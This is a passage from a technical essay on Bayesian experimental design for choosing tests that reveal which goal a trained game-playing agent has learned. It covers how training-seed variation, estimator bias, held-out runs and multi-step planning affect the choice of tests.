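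The gap between the two scores has no upper limit in general. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues prove this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) for a model that learns an unknown curve from noisy measurements. They want to know the curve's height between 0 and 1, but they measure it at more and more points, spaced farther apart and farther from that interval. In the limit, the information about the whole curve grows to infinity, while the information about the interval shrinks to zero.

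They also found that when they used information about all the model's parameters to choose which examples to label, the resulting model became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew. A larger pool contained more obscure examples that were highly informative about irrelevant things. A tester who uses the joint EIG should expect the same problem with a long menu of tests, which is likely to contain more tests like Test 3.

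Testers still have reasons to care about the seed. Learning about the system's training run can make later tests easier to interpret, which matters when planning several tests. Some testers may also care less about the goal than about how the system will behave in certain situations after release. Bickford Smith and colleagues' alternative score suits them because it measures information about predictions in those situations, so a habit that came from the seed counts if it affects what the system does there.

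### When the best test changes

In the four-test example, the tester picks from a fixed menu. Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give an example with a dial that the experimenter can set anywhere between 0 and 1. There are two unknown numbers, θ, which the experimenter wants to know, and η, which is a nuisance. Each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). With the dial at d, the experiment returns two readings,

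$$y_1 = d\,\theta + \varepsilon_1, \qquad y_2 = (1-d)\,\eta + \varepsilon_2,$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent measurement errors with variance σ². Turning the dial up makes the reading of θ clearer and the reading of η fainter. The two scores are

$$\text{joint: } \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\left((1-d)^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(d^2+\sigma^2\right)}{\sigma^4}, \qquad \text{marginal: } \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

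The marginal score rises until d = 1, where the experimenter measures only θ. Feng and Marzouk give d = 1/2, an even split between the two unknowns, as the best setting for the joint score. That holds when σ² is below 1/8. With more noise, working through the formula shows that an even split leaves both measurements too weak, and the joint score is highest at d = 0 and d = 1.

Suppose σ² = 0.01. At d = 1/2 the joint score is 4.70 bits, but only 2.35 of them are about θ. At d = 1 the joint score drops to 3.33 bits, all of them about θ. An experimenter who maximized the joint score would give up almost a third of the available information about θ to learn about a nuisance variable.

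The example is gentler than the tester's problem in one respect. Feng and Marzouk's nuisance variable has a reading to itself, so it never obscures θ, whereas the seed and the goal both affect the same behaviour. To see what difference this makes, suppose that there is only one reading, y = aθ + bη + ε. Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, describe the information in problems of this kind as a signal-to-noise ratio. It depends on the total variance of the reading, divided by the variance that would remain if θ were fixed. Here that gives

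$$I(\theta;y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{a^2+b^2+\sigma^2}{b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The nuisance variable now adds to the noise. With σ² = 0.01 and a = 1, the reading gives 3.33 bits about θ if b is 0, but only 0.50 bits if b is 1. Raising a to 3 while keeping b at 1 increases this to 1.65 bits. So a test can still be good when the seed strongly affects its result, provided the goal affects it more.

### Scores that look similar

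Averaging over seeds takes many training runs. Three simpler alternatives are to train one surrogate for each goal, compare only average behaviour, or subtract a penalty for spread. The table shows how each alternative scores the four tests.

| | Marginal EIG (bits) | One surrogate per goal, on average (bits) | Difference in coin rate | Marginal EIG minus seed term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
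| Test 2 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 70 points | 0.397 |
| Test 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Test 4 | 0.029 | 0.52 | 20 points | −0.942 |

With one surrogate per goal, a test can score a full bit because of a chance difference between the two surrogates, as with the upper and lower paths earlier. This happens half the time in Test 3 and 52% of the time in Test 4. Otherwise the score is zero, which gives the averages in the table.

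A tester who chose Test 4 because of that score would be certain of the goal but right only about 54% of the time. Test 4 allows 60%, and the tester falls short of that because the single surrogates sometimes have the habits reversed. In 16% of cases, the coin-goal surrogate ignores the coin and the end-goal surrogate takes it.

Established methods can have a similar weakness. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) describes criteria that compare rival models' predictions using one fitted set of parameters per model, though it adds a term for uncertainty about those parameters. A tester with only one surrogate per goal cannot estimate such a term.

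**Average behaviour.** *GPdoemd* (2018), a paper on a software package for choosing experiments, credits Hunter and Reiner with a 1965 rule to test where the models' predictions differ most. This rule puts the four tests in the right order if the tester trains enough surrogates and compares each goal's average coin rate. It works because, when the tester runs one episode with a yes-or-no outcome, the average rate fully specifies a goal's prediction.

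The size of the difference in rates is still misleading. It makes Test 4 look more than a quarter as good as Test 2, but Test 4 gives only about 7% as much information. Equal differences can also give different amounts of information. Rates of 0% and 20% give 0.108 bits, almost four times as much as rates of 40% and 60%, because taking the coin would rule out the goal with the 0% rate.

The rule does worse when the tester records more than a yes or no. Suppose coin-goal surrogates finish a level in 300 steps on average and end-goal surrogates in 280. The 20-step gap is strong evidence if runs with the same goal vary by only 5 steps, and weak evidence if they vary by 100. Box and Hill raised this problem in 1967, according to *GPdoemd*, objecting that the older rule ignores how confident one can be in the predictions.

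Dividing the difference by the spread helps in that case, but not when the averages are equal. In a hypothetical fifth test, the level has an end wall on each side and the agent starts in the middle, next to the coin. Every coin-goal surrogate takes the coin and stays there. Half the end-goal runs always go to the left wall, and half always go to the right. The average final position is the middle of the level for both goals, so the difference is zero. Yet a single episode shows which goal the agent has, so the marginal EIG is a full bit.

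With more than two candidate goals, adding up the differences between pairs can also favour the less informative test. Suppose that on one test, surrogates for two of four goals stop at position 0 and surrogates for the other two stop at position 100. On another test, the four groups stop at 0, 33, 67 and 100. The differences add up to 400 on the first test and 334 on the second, but the first narrows four goals down to two (1 bit), whereas the second identifies the goal (2 bits). *GPdoemd* reports a similar criticism of Box and Hill's own criterion, which can favour experiments where the models' predictions fall into widely separated clumps.

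**A penalty for spread.** A cautious tester might subtract some multiple λ of the within-goal spread, measured by the seed term, from the marginal EIG. With λ = 1, Test 2 still scores highest of the first four tests, but Test 4 scores far below Test 1, although Test 4 gives a little information about the goal and Test 1 gives none. The fifth test identifies the goal every time, but it has a seed term of half a bit because the direction that an end-goal agent takes depends on its seed. Its score falls to 0.5 with λ = 1 and to zero, the same as Test 1, with λ = 2. Once λ is above about 1.2, the tester would choose Test 2 over the fifth test.

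The penalty is a mistake because the marginal EIG already accounts for the harm that spread does. When differences between seeds make a goal's prediction less certain, H(Y | G) goes up and the score goes down. Subtracting the seed term as well counts that harm twice, and also penalizes spread that does no harm. If the tester starts from the joint EIG instead, subtracting the seed term once (λ = 1) gives exactly the marginal EIG, by the chain rule, and any other value of λ gives a different score.

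*Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2026) proposes a similar-looking penalty for a different purpose. It scores an experiment by U − λV, where U is the expected information gain and V is the variance of that gain across possible outcomes. Someone who can run only one expensive experiment may accept a slightly lower average gain to reduce the risk of learning almost nothing.

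This penalty doesn't remove tests that only separate seeds. In Tests 3 and 4, either outcome gives 1 bit about goal and seed together, so V is zero and the joint score stays at 1 bit for any λ. In Test 2 the gain is 0.316 bits if the system takes the coin and 0.497 if it doesn't, so the penalty would lower the score of only the useful test. Shen and Huan's penalty makes sense for a risk-averse tester, but only after averaging over the seeds.

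### Surrogates don't have to agree

A test can be good even if surrogates for the same goal behave differently on it. On the fifth test, for example, the end-goal surrogates do opposite things, but none of them does what a coin-goal surrogate would do. The marginal EIG reaches its maximum, H(G), whenever each possible outcome can occur under only one goal, however many different outcomes each goal allows.

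Within-goal spread makes a test less informative when it causes the predictions for different goals to overlap. The amount of overlap depends partly on what the tester records. In the fifth level, the test still gives a full bit if the tester records only whether the agent moved away from the middle, because that record doesn't show the spread. If the tester instead records only whether the agent went left, half the end-goal runs look like coin-goal runs, and the marginal EIG falls to 0.311 bits.

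The fifth test also shows why the tester needs several surrogates even for a test that separates the goals perfectly. Suppose the tester has only one surrogate for each goal, and the end-goal surrogate goes left. The tester would correctly give the test 1 bit. But if the tested system then went right, which neither surrogate did, the tester would have assigned that outcome zero probability under both goals, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

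A tester who requires the surrogates to agree would reject the fifth test and keep Test 1, on which all the surrogates agree but the tester learns nothing. Surrogates are also most likely to agree on tests close to their training, where a difference in goals may not show.

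## Estimating the score from a small number of training runs

The scores in the four-test example assumed that the tester knew exactly how often each goal leads to each outcome. A real tester has only K surrogates per goal. If the tester estimates p(y | g) as the observed frequency of each outcome among those K runs and puts these frequencies into the formula for the marginal EIG, worthless tests look useful.

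In Test 3, half the training runs for each goal always take the coin and the other half never do, so the true score is zero. With one run per goal, the average estimate is 0.5 bits, as before. With two runs per goal, there is a 1 in 8 chance that both runs for one goal take the coin and both runs for the other ignore it, in which case the estimate is 1 bit. Half the time, the runs agree for one goal and disagree for the other, and the estimate is 0.31 bits. In the remaining cases it is zero, so the average estimate is 0.28 bits.

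| Runs per goal | Average estimate for Test 3 (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

For larger K, the average is roughly 0.36/K. Recording more detailed outcomes increases the error. For example, if a test has five possible outcomes and the seed alone determines which one occurs, ten runs per goal give an average estimate of roughly 0.15 bits, even though the test provides no information about the goal.

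The estimate is too high on average for every test, not just this one. For fixed p(g), the marginal EIG is a convex function of the predictions p(y | g), so by Jensen's inequality, random errors in the predictions raise the average score. The size of the error depends on how much runs with the same goal differ. In Test 2 all such runs behave alike, so one run per goal gives the right estimate if the tester plays enough episodes. Scores are inflated most for tests like Test 3, where the seed matters most, so the error distorts the ranking of tests as well as their individual scores.

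### Luck on a long menu

Subtracting 0.36/K from each score would roughly correct the average, but not the highest score on a menu, which is the one the tester acts on.

With four runs per goal, the chance that a test like Test 3 splits the goals perfectly by luck is 2 in 256, or 1 in 128. If the menu has 100 independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 54%.

A worthless test doesn't need a perfect split to beat a good one. If all four coin-goal runs take the coin and one end-goal run does too, the estimate is 0.55 bits, well above the 0.397 bits that Test 2 is really worth. About seven of the 100 worthless tests will score higher than Test 2's true value. Even with ten runs per goal, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will match or beat it. (Real tests are not independent, because the same surrogates play all of them and a habit such as keeping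 left may show up on many levels. A menu of 100 similar tests offers fewer separate chances for luck than these figures assume.)

### Simulating outcomes and predicting them with other runs

Feng and Marzouk estimate the marginal score without using the same draws to produce an outcome and to predict it. In the tester's terms, their nested Monte Carlo estimator works like this:

1. Draw a goal g and a seed s at random, let that policy play the test, and record the outcome y.
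2. Draw M₂ new seeds for the same goal and average p(y | g, s) over them. This estimates p(y | g).
3. Draw M₁ new pairs of goal and seed and average the probability of y over them. This estimates p(y).
4. Take the logarithm of the first average minus the logarithm of the second.
5. Repeat all of this N times and average the results.

Steps 1 and 5 form an outer loop over simulated outcomes, and steps 2 and 3 are two inner averages. Written out, with i numbering the simulated outcomes, the estimate is

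$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{M_2}\sum_{k=1}^{M_2} p(y_i \mid g_i, s_{ik}) - \log_2 \frac{1}{M_1}\sum_{j=1}^{M_1} p(y_i \mid g_{ij}, s_{ij})\right].$$

Each inner average is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. If the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, the mean of the logarithms is −1.21, whereas the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. An error of this kind in p(y | g) lowers the score. In p(y) it raises the score, because the formula subtracts that logarithm. Feng and Marzouk show that the leading bias is

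$$\frac{C_1}{M_1} - \frac{C_2}{M_2},$$

where C₁ and C₂ are positive numbers that grow with the relative variance of the terms in each average. The bias can therefore have either sign. If there were no nuisance variable, p(y | g) would need no averaging, C₂ would be zero, and the bias would always be upward.

In Test 3, if the tester predicts each simulated outcome from M other runs per goal and uses those runs for both inner averages, the leading bias is about −0.36/M bits. Reusing runs instead gives a leading bias of about +0.36/K bits, because a chance habit then counts both as an outcome and as part of the tester's prediction.

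This leading term does not account for estimated probabilities of zero. With four other runs for a goal in Test 3, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of them shows the simulated outcome, which makes the estimated probability zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Feng and Marzouk's examples have continuous measurement noise, which gives every outcome some probability, but a trained policy may do the same thing in every episode. The tester can avoid zeros by adding a small amount, such as half a run, to the count of every possible outcome.

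Too few inner draws can also bring back the preference for tests that reveal the wrong thing. In an example with one parameter of interest and three nuisance parameters, Feng and Marzouk ran the plain estimator with 50 simulated outcomes and 500 draws in each inner average. The upward bias was largest for designs that pinned down all four parameters together, so the estimated marginal score peaked at designs that were not the best for the parameter of interest.

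In most published applications a draw is one run of a simulator, and the experimenter can improve accuracy by taking more draws. Bartuska and colleagues calculate that the computation grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times the computation. They also find that inner draws are best divided in proportion to √C₁ and √C₂. A tester has less freedom, because simulating more outcomes requires only more episodes, but each new seed for the inner averages requires another training run. The tester can make N very large, but M can't exceed the number of surrogates, and the leading bias depends only on M.

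### Shortcuts that training seeds don't allow

Much of the research on this estimator aims to reduce the number of inner draws it needs. Feng and Marzouk use importance sampling. For each simulated outcome, they use earlier draws to identify the parameter values that could plausibly have produced it. They then take new draws mostly from that region and reweight them to correct for the uneven sampling. They tested this on an experiment in which a gamma-ray source moves at chosen speeds to locate the centre of an absorption peak, with the height, width and baseline of the signal as nuisance parameters. For the same number of model evaluations, the mean squared error fell by up to two orders of magnitude.

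To copy this, a tester would have to draw seeds that are likely to produce a given habit, but nobody knows how to pick a seed that will make a policy take the upper path without training the policy and checking. The tester can still reuse earlier evaluations in the same way. Once the surrogates are trained, each one can help predict every simulated outcome that it didn't produce.

Bartuska and colleagues reduce the sampling with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the most probable parameter values. One of their two estimators uses the bell curve in place of both inner averages, which introduces an error that more sampling can't remove. The other keeps both inner averages but uses bell curves to choose where to draw, so it needs fewer draws. Both estimators require Gaussian measurement noise and a model whose predictions change smoothly with the nuisance parameters. Their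 derivation also assumes a single best-fitting value.

A seed has no such structure, because seeds 41 and 42 are no more alike than any other two, so there is no slope from one to the next. The tester could instead treat the network's weights as the nuisance variable, since behaviour changes smoothly with them. But training can end at many different sets of weights that produce equally good play, and a single bell curve would describe only one of them. The tester also has no formula for how likely training is to reach each set.

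A second shortcut removes the extra inner average. Bartuska, Espath and Tempone (2023), in *Small-noise approximation for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty*, treat the effect of the nuisance parameters as linear and add the resulting variance to the measurement noise. Without this shortcut, they calculate, averaging over nuisance parameters can quadruple the number of inner draws. The method requires Gaussian nuisance parameters, a smooth model, and nuisance variation that is small compared with the measurement error.

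Because of the last condition, the approximation fails when the seed matters a lot compared with chance within an episode, which is when the tester most needs to average over it. The idea can still help when the outcome is a single number. If finishing times vary between runs in a roughly bell-shaped way, the tester can describe each goal by a mean and a variance that includes the differences between runs, which takes fewer runs to estimate than a full distribution. This would be a mistake for the earlier level with a wall on each side, where no end-goal run stops near the average.

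### Guessing the goal from behaviour

Counting outcomes works for a yes-or-no record but not for a full path through a level, because every path may be different. A policy gives a probability for each action, so the tester can replay a recorded path through every surrogate and multiply the probabilities. But over hundreds of actions, the products differ enormously. If one surrogate gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, the first product is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the second after 300 actions. The inner average then depends almost entirely on whichever surrogate's movements best match the recorded path.

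The alternative is to train a classifier, a model that takes a record of behaviour and gives a probability q(g | y) for each goal. If the classifier can tell the goals apart on new runs, the behaviour must contain information about the goal. The exact relation is

$$I(G;Y) \;\ge\; H(G) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(g \mid y)\right],$$

where the average is over goals and behaviour from runs that the classifier has not trained on. The difference between the two sides is

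$$\sum_y p(y)\sum_g p(g \mid y)\log_2\frac{p(g \mid y)}{q(g \mid y)},$$

which is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the correct probabilities and the classifier's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. A poor classifier therefore makes a test look worse than it is, and no classifier can make it look better on average.

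The classifier needs accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses. In Test 2, the correct probability of the coin goal is 82% if the system takes the coin, and the correct probability of the end goal is 89% if it doesn't. A classifier that gives these probabilities scores the full 0.397 bits. Another classifier might make the same guesses, and be right just as often (85% of the time), but assign each guess a probability of 99%. It would score −0.01 bits, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A tester who saw only that score would discard Test 2, even though it is the best of the four tests.

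Some lower bounds don't suit this problem. In *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015) used a bound to choose where to measure underground pollution, partly to avoid the bias of nested estimates. They assumed Gaussian measurement noise of a fixed size, which makes H(Y | G) the same for every design, so only the uncertainty about the outcome, H(Y), affects the ranking. A tester who made the same assumption would rank Test 3, with an H(Y) of 1 bit, just above Test 2, with 0.993 bits.

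### Ranking environments with a trained model

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to the classifier approach to find puzzles that reveal how a person plans. The player sees a tree of hidden rewards, pays to uncover some of them, and then chooses a path. The researchers varied the size of the tree and simulated players who look one, two or three steps ahead and remember either two or five uncovered rewards. They then trained a neural network to infer a player's lookahead and memory from a batch of games.

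Since the players followed a known formula, the researchers could also calculate the exact expected information gain. For binary trees of depth two to five, the exact scores were 0, 0.97, 1.32 and 1.40, and the network's predictions averaged 0.03, 1.00, 1.29 and 1.42 over five trainings. The network ranked the trees correctly every time, but this was an easy test, because a rule that always prefers the largest tree also ranked them correctly. On a set of eight trees with two or three branches at each node, the network's rank correlation with the exact order was 0.905 or 0.952 (the paper gives both figures).

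The network was much worse at inferring the settings than at ranking the trees. On the best tree, it correctly identified a player's look-ahead and memory 46% of the time, compared with 88% for the exact calculation. The good ranking came from a separate output, which the researchers had trained on exact information gains. Without that training, they had to rank trees by how far the network's inferred probabilities moved from their starting values. In the experiments on look-ahead alone, this method usually picked the wrong tree.

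A tester has no exact scores to train on, so the success of the separate output doesn't apply here. The study also had no nuisance variable, because all simulated players with the same settings follow the same rule. New games were therefore enough to check the network, and the researchers could generate as many as they liked. A tester with ten surrogates per goal has only ten independent examples of each goal, however many episodes the surrogates play.

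Two of the study's results are still useful warnings. The smallest tree revealed nothing about the player, yet the network's score for it ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across experiments, so a small positive score from a trained model may correspond to a true score of zero. Dubey and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier, a random forest, which identified the settings correctly in 76% of its training examples but only 32% of new ones, compared with 17% expected by chance.

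### Holding out whole runs

Data for a classifier of candidate goals needs to be split by surrogate, not just by episode. If the tester divides episodes at random, every surrogate contributes to both the training set and the held-out set. The classifier can then learn to recognize individual surrogates by their habits, such as jumping early or keeping to the upper path, and associate each with its goal. It may identify the goal in every held-out episode even if the test is worthless. With enough episodes, its score approaches the estimate from reused runs and has the same upward bias.

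The tester should therefore hold out all the episodes of a run together. With few surrogates, it makes sense to hold out one run for each goal, train the classifier on the rest, score it on the held-out pair, and repeat until every run has been held out. Removing the same number of runs from each goal keeps the training set balanced. The tester also has to choose the classifier's size and settings without using the held-out runs.

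Scores from held-out runs are too low on average and scores from reused runs are too high, so reporting both shows roughly how much the small number of runs matters. If a test scores 0.6 bits on reused runs and −0.1 on held-out ones, the tester needs more surrogates before drawing any conclusion.

Holding out runs still doesn't detect a perfect split that arose by chance. If, by chance, all four coin-goal runs take the coin and all four end-goal runs ignore it, any three runs from each goal will correctly predict the fourth. The surest remedy is to use the existing runs to choose a shortlist, then train new runs and score only the shortlisted tests on them. A worthless test that split the first eight runs perfectly has a 1 in 256 chance of splitting eight new runs the same way.

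### Shuffling the goal labels

Before training new runs, the tester can check how often chance alone would produce such a high score by repeatedly shuffling the goal labels among the surrogates and recalculating the scores. Only the labels change, so each surrogate's episodes and test results stay together. Shuffling labels episode by episode would give different labels to episodes from the same run and make almost any strong habit look like evidence about the goal.

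There are 35 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four. If a test separates the real groups perfectly, no other division does as well, so a test chosen in advance has a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of doing this by luck. With three runs per goal there are only ten divisions, so the chance rises to 10%.

A tester who chooses a test from a menu should compare its score with the highest score of any test on the menu under each division. With 100 independent copies of Test 3, about 54% of the divisions would give a perfect split on some test, so a perfect score on that menu would be no evidence of a useful test. A low probability under shuffling shows only that the goal label makes some difference to behaviour, and that difference may be too small to be useful.

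### Reporting the uncertainty

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. It draws many new sets of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates the score for each set. The tester has to draw whole runs, for the same reason as before. Even then, the bootstrap fails when the runs split perfectly, which is when the tester most needs it. Every new set then also splits perfectly, so both ends of the interval are 1 bit.

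For a yes-or-no outcome, it is safer to put an interval on each goal's rate first. If all four of four coin-goal runs take the coin, the standard exact 95% interval for the share of all such runs that would take it is 40% to 100%. If none of four end-goal runs takes it, the interval is 0% to 60%. These intervals overlap, so the score could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. If all ten of ten coin-goal runs and none of ten end-goal runs take the coin, the intervals are 69% to 100% and 0% to 31%, and the score is at least 0.11 bits. These intervals don't account for choosing the test from many candidates.

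Reporting an interval for the difference between the two best tests also helps, since that difference decides which one to run. Dubey and colleagues found a difference of 0.085 between their two best trees, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.161, based on 120 simulated batches of games for each tree. A tester should calculate the difference using the same surrogates for both tests, so that a surrogate's general tendencies affect both scores alike.

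### More runs or more episodes

Whether to train more surrogates or play more episodes depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose a goal has K surrogates and each plays n episodes of a test. Write B for the variance between surrogates in how often they take the coin, and W for the average variance between episodes of the same surrogate. The variance of the estimated coin rate for that goal is

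$$\frac{1}{K}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right).$$

More episodes reduce only the second term. In Test 3, W is zero, so a second episode adds nothing. In Test 2, B is zero, so only the total number of episodes matters.

For an intermediate case, suppose B is 0.05 and W is 0.2. With ten episodes per surrogate, the variance is 0.07/K. Playing a thousand episodes per surrogate would reduce it to about 0.05/K, whereas doubling the number of surrogates would halve it.

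Costs matter too. If training one surrogate costs as much as c episodes, and each surrogate plays T different tests, the best number of episodes per test is

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c}{T}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}.$$

A CoinRun agent trains for 200 million steps, so c is 400,000 if an episode takes 500 steps and a step takes the same compute in training and testing. With 100 tests and the variances above, the formula gives about 126 episodes per test. Beyond that number, any remaining compute is better used on new surrogates. B and W differ from test to test, so estimating them from a first batch of runs helps the tester decide how many more to train.

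## Planning several tests of the same trained system

Testers rarely stop after one episode. But the tested system came from a single training run, so any habits its seed produced are present in every test. Ten results may all reflect the same habit, as with the ten forks earlier.

Suppose the system plays n tests, with outcomes y₁ to yₙ. If its weights stay frozen and it remembers nothing from one test to the next, the outcomes are independent once the goal and the seed are fixed, because only chance within each episode remains. For a single seed, the probability of the whole record is the product of the separate probabilities. The tester doesn't know the seed, so the prediction for a goal is the average of this product over seeds:

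$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid g) = \sum_s p(s \mid g)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid g,s).$$

A tester who has already worked out the marginal prediction for each test may be tempted to multiply those instead:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid g) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_s p(s \mid g)\,p(y_i \mid g,s).$$

This formula averages over the seed separately for each test, as if each test used a newly trained system. The two formulas agree if all surrogates for the same goal behave alike, or if the seed affects only one of the tests. Otherwise they can give very different values. As Foster notes, test results are independent conditional on all the unknowns, but not conditional on the quantity of interest alone.

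### Repeating a test

In Test 4 of the earlier example, 60% of coin-goal runs and 40% of end-goal runs always take the coin, and the rest never do. Suppose the tested system plays Test 4 ten times and takes the coin every time. If we multiply the marginal predictions, this record is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as probable under the coin goal as under the end goal, which raises the probability of the coin goal from 50% to 98%.

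When the calculation uses the same seed for all ten episodes, the record has probability 0.6 under the coin goal and 0.4 under the end goal, so the probability of the coin goal is only 60%. The first episode alone gives that figure, and the other nine don't change it. A system playing Test 4 takes the coin either ten times or never, so a tester who multiplies the episodes' probabilities as if they were independent will always claim 98% confidence and will be right 60% of the time.

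Repetition does help on Test 2, where the coin rates are 90% and 20% for every seed, so each episode provides new evidence. The tester names the goal correctly 85% of the time after one episode, 97% after five and more than 99% after ten.

Most real tests probably lie between these two. Suppose three quarters of coin-goal runs take the coin in 80% of episodes and the rest take it in 20%, while for end-goal runs the shares are reversed. If the system takes the coin in one episode, the coin goal is 65% probable. If it takes the coin in eight of ten episodes, the probability rises to 75%, because the tester can now be almost sure that the system is one of the 80% kind. More episodes can't raise it further, but multiplying the marginal predictions for the ten episodes would wrongly give 98%. In general, repeating a test can't reveal more about the goal than the tester would learn from knowing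 exactly how often this system produces each outcome.

### A fixed seed and fresh chance

In *Optimal design of large-scale Bayesian linear inverse problems under reducible model uncertainty*, Alexanderian, Petra and colleagues (2020) call an uncertainty reducible if inference from the data can shrink it, and irreducible if that is impossible or impractical. In their example, sensors measure a spreading contaminant to work out how its source varied over time. The initial state is also unknown, but it is the same for every sensor, so the readings contain information about it too. The method infers both unknowns but places the sensors to minimize the remaining uncertainty about the source alone.

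Uncertainty about the tested system's seed is reducible in this sense because each result makes some habits more probable than others, even though the tester will never work out the seed number. Chance within an episode, such as randomly sampled actions, is irreducible because it is drawn anew in each episode. In the correct formula, the average over seeds is outside the product, and chance within an episode is inside it, as part of p(yᵢ | g, s).

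*Optimal experimental design under irreducible uncertainty for linear inverse problems* (2019) gives a method for choosing the sensor locations with the lowest expected posterior variance when some uncertainty is irreducible. A tester who treated uncertainty about the seed as irreducible would give up the chance to learn about the seed.

Published formulas differ on whether repeated observations share one value of the nuisance parameters, so a tester should check before copying one. In their paper on Laplace approximations, Bartuska and colleagues treat the nuisance parameters as reducible and keep one value for all repeated observations. In their small-noise paper, they leave open whether the uncertainty is reducible, and the derivation averages over the parameters separately for each observation. With several observations, that amounts to drawing a new value each time, which would repeat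 the mistake with Test 4.

Separate averages would be right if the developers had trained ten systems in the same way and each had played Test 4 once. Ten coins would then be ten pieces of evidence, and 98% would be the correct answer, provided all ten had the same goal.

### Two tests that are worthless separately

Because the seed is fixed, a test with a marginal EIG of zero can still be worth running. Suppose training gives each policy a habit of taking either the upper or lower path when nothing else matters, and the two habits are equally common under both goals. The tester has two levels.

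- **The plain fork.** This is the earlier level where the two paths meet again before the coin, so every agent follows its habit.
- **The switching fork.** The coin appears only after the agent has entered one path, and it appears on the other. An agent seeking the coin turns back and changes paths, while an agent seeking the end of the level carries on.

The tester's log shows only the path by which the agent finally left each fork.

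| Habit | Goal | Plain fork | Switching fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Get the coin | Upper | Lower |
| Upper | Reach the end | Upper | Upper |
| Lower | Get the coin | Lower | Upper |
| Lower | Reach the end | Lower | Lower |

On either fork alone, the agent leaves by the upper path half the time under both goals, so each test has a marginal EIG of zero. Together they identify the goal. If the agent left the two forks by different paths it was seeking the coin, and otherwise it was seeking the end. By the chain rule,

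$$I(G;Y_1,Y_2) = I(G;Y_1) + I(G;Y_2 \mid Y_1) = 0 + 1 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The plain fork measures a baseline, and the switching fork shows whether the system departs from it. (A log that also recorded the agent turning back would give the full bit from the switching fork alone, so it is worth looking for a better record before adding a second test.)

A one-step planner, which always runs the test with the highest marginal EIG, scores both forks at zero. Foster gives an abstract version of this example that adds many dummy tests to the menu. The dummies also score zero, so the planner picks at random. If the menu has the two forks and 98 dummies, and the planner never repeats a test, it will need about 35 tests on average to learn the goal, while a planner that scored pairs of tests would need two.

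### Planning more than one step ahead

One-step planning often works well, and there are theorems that explain why. If outcomes were independent given the goal, tests would have diminishing returns: a test would never add more information after other tests than before them. Foster shows that, in this case, a list built by adding the most informative test each time gives at least 63% of the information that the best list of the same length would give. Amin and Singh give a similar guarantee for choosing environments one at a time to infer a reward, but they consider an agent that behaves optimally and has no seed.

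A shared seed violates this condition. The switching fork provides no information on its own but a full bit after the plain fork, the opposite of diminishing returns. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) describe the same problem in medicine in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. A doctor wants to know which treatment to give, but test results depend on the patient's illness. The results are independent given the illness, but not given the treatment, because several illnesses may call for the same treatment. In tests of a trained system, the policy corresponds to the illness and the goal to the treatment.

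Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) prove in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that a planner that looks only one test ahead can need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan, where n is the number of hypotheses (here, policies).

The number of tests needed depends on whether the tester can choose later tests based on earlier results, and on how far ahead the tester plans. Suppose policies have eight equally common habits. A sorting test shows which habit a system has, and each of eight follow-up tests reveals the goal only for systems with one particular habit. A tester who must fix the list in advance needs all eight follow-ups to be sure of the goal. A tester who plans one step ahead skips the sorting test, because it gives no information about the goal by itself, while each follow-up gives 0.125 bits. This tester tries the follow-ups one by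 one and needs 4.5 on average. A tester who plans two steps ahead, and can choose the second test based on the first result, runs the sorting test and then the matching follow-up, so two tests are enough.

With 100 yes-or-no tests on the menu, the amount of scoring is as follows.

| Method | Scores to calculate |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | 100 |
| Best fixed pair | 4,950 |
| Two steps, with the second depending on the first result | 19,800 |
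| Best fixed list of five | 75,287,520 |

Each score uses the existing table of surrogate behaviour, so none of this requires more training. Looking two steps ahead is easily feasible, but looking further soon becomes impractical because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. A fixed list still makes sense if the tester has to build all the levels at once or has only one session with the system.

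The more serious problem is that more of the candidate plans look perfect by luck when each plan contains more tests. Suppose the menu is again 100 independent copies of the worthless Test 3. With four runs per goal, about 2.8% of pairs (137 of 4,950) will separate the goals perfectly by luck, compared with 0.8% of single tests. With ten runs per goal, the expected number of such pairs falls to 0.03, so scoring pairs becomes reasonable, but over 3 million of the fixed lists of five would still look perfect. A tester who plans further ahead therefore needs more surrogates, and should score the chosen plan on new ones.

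### A one-step rule that values habits

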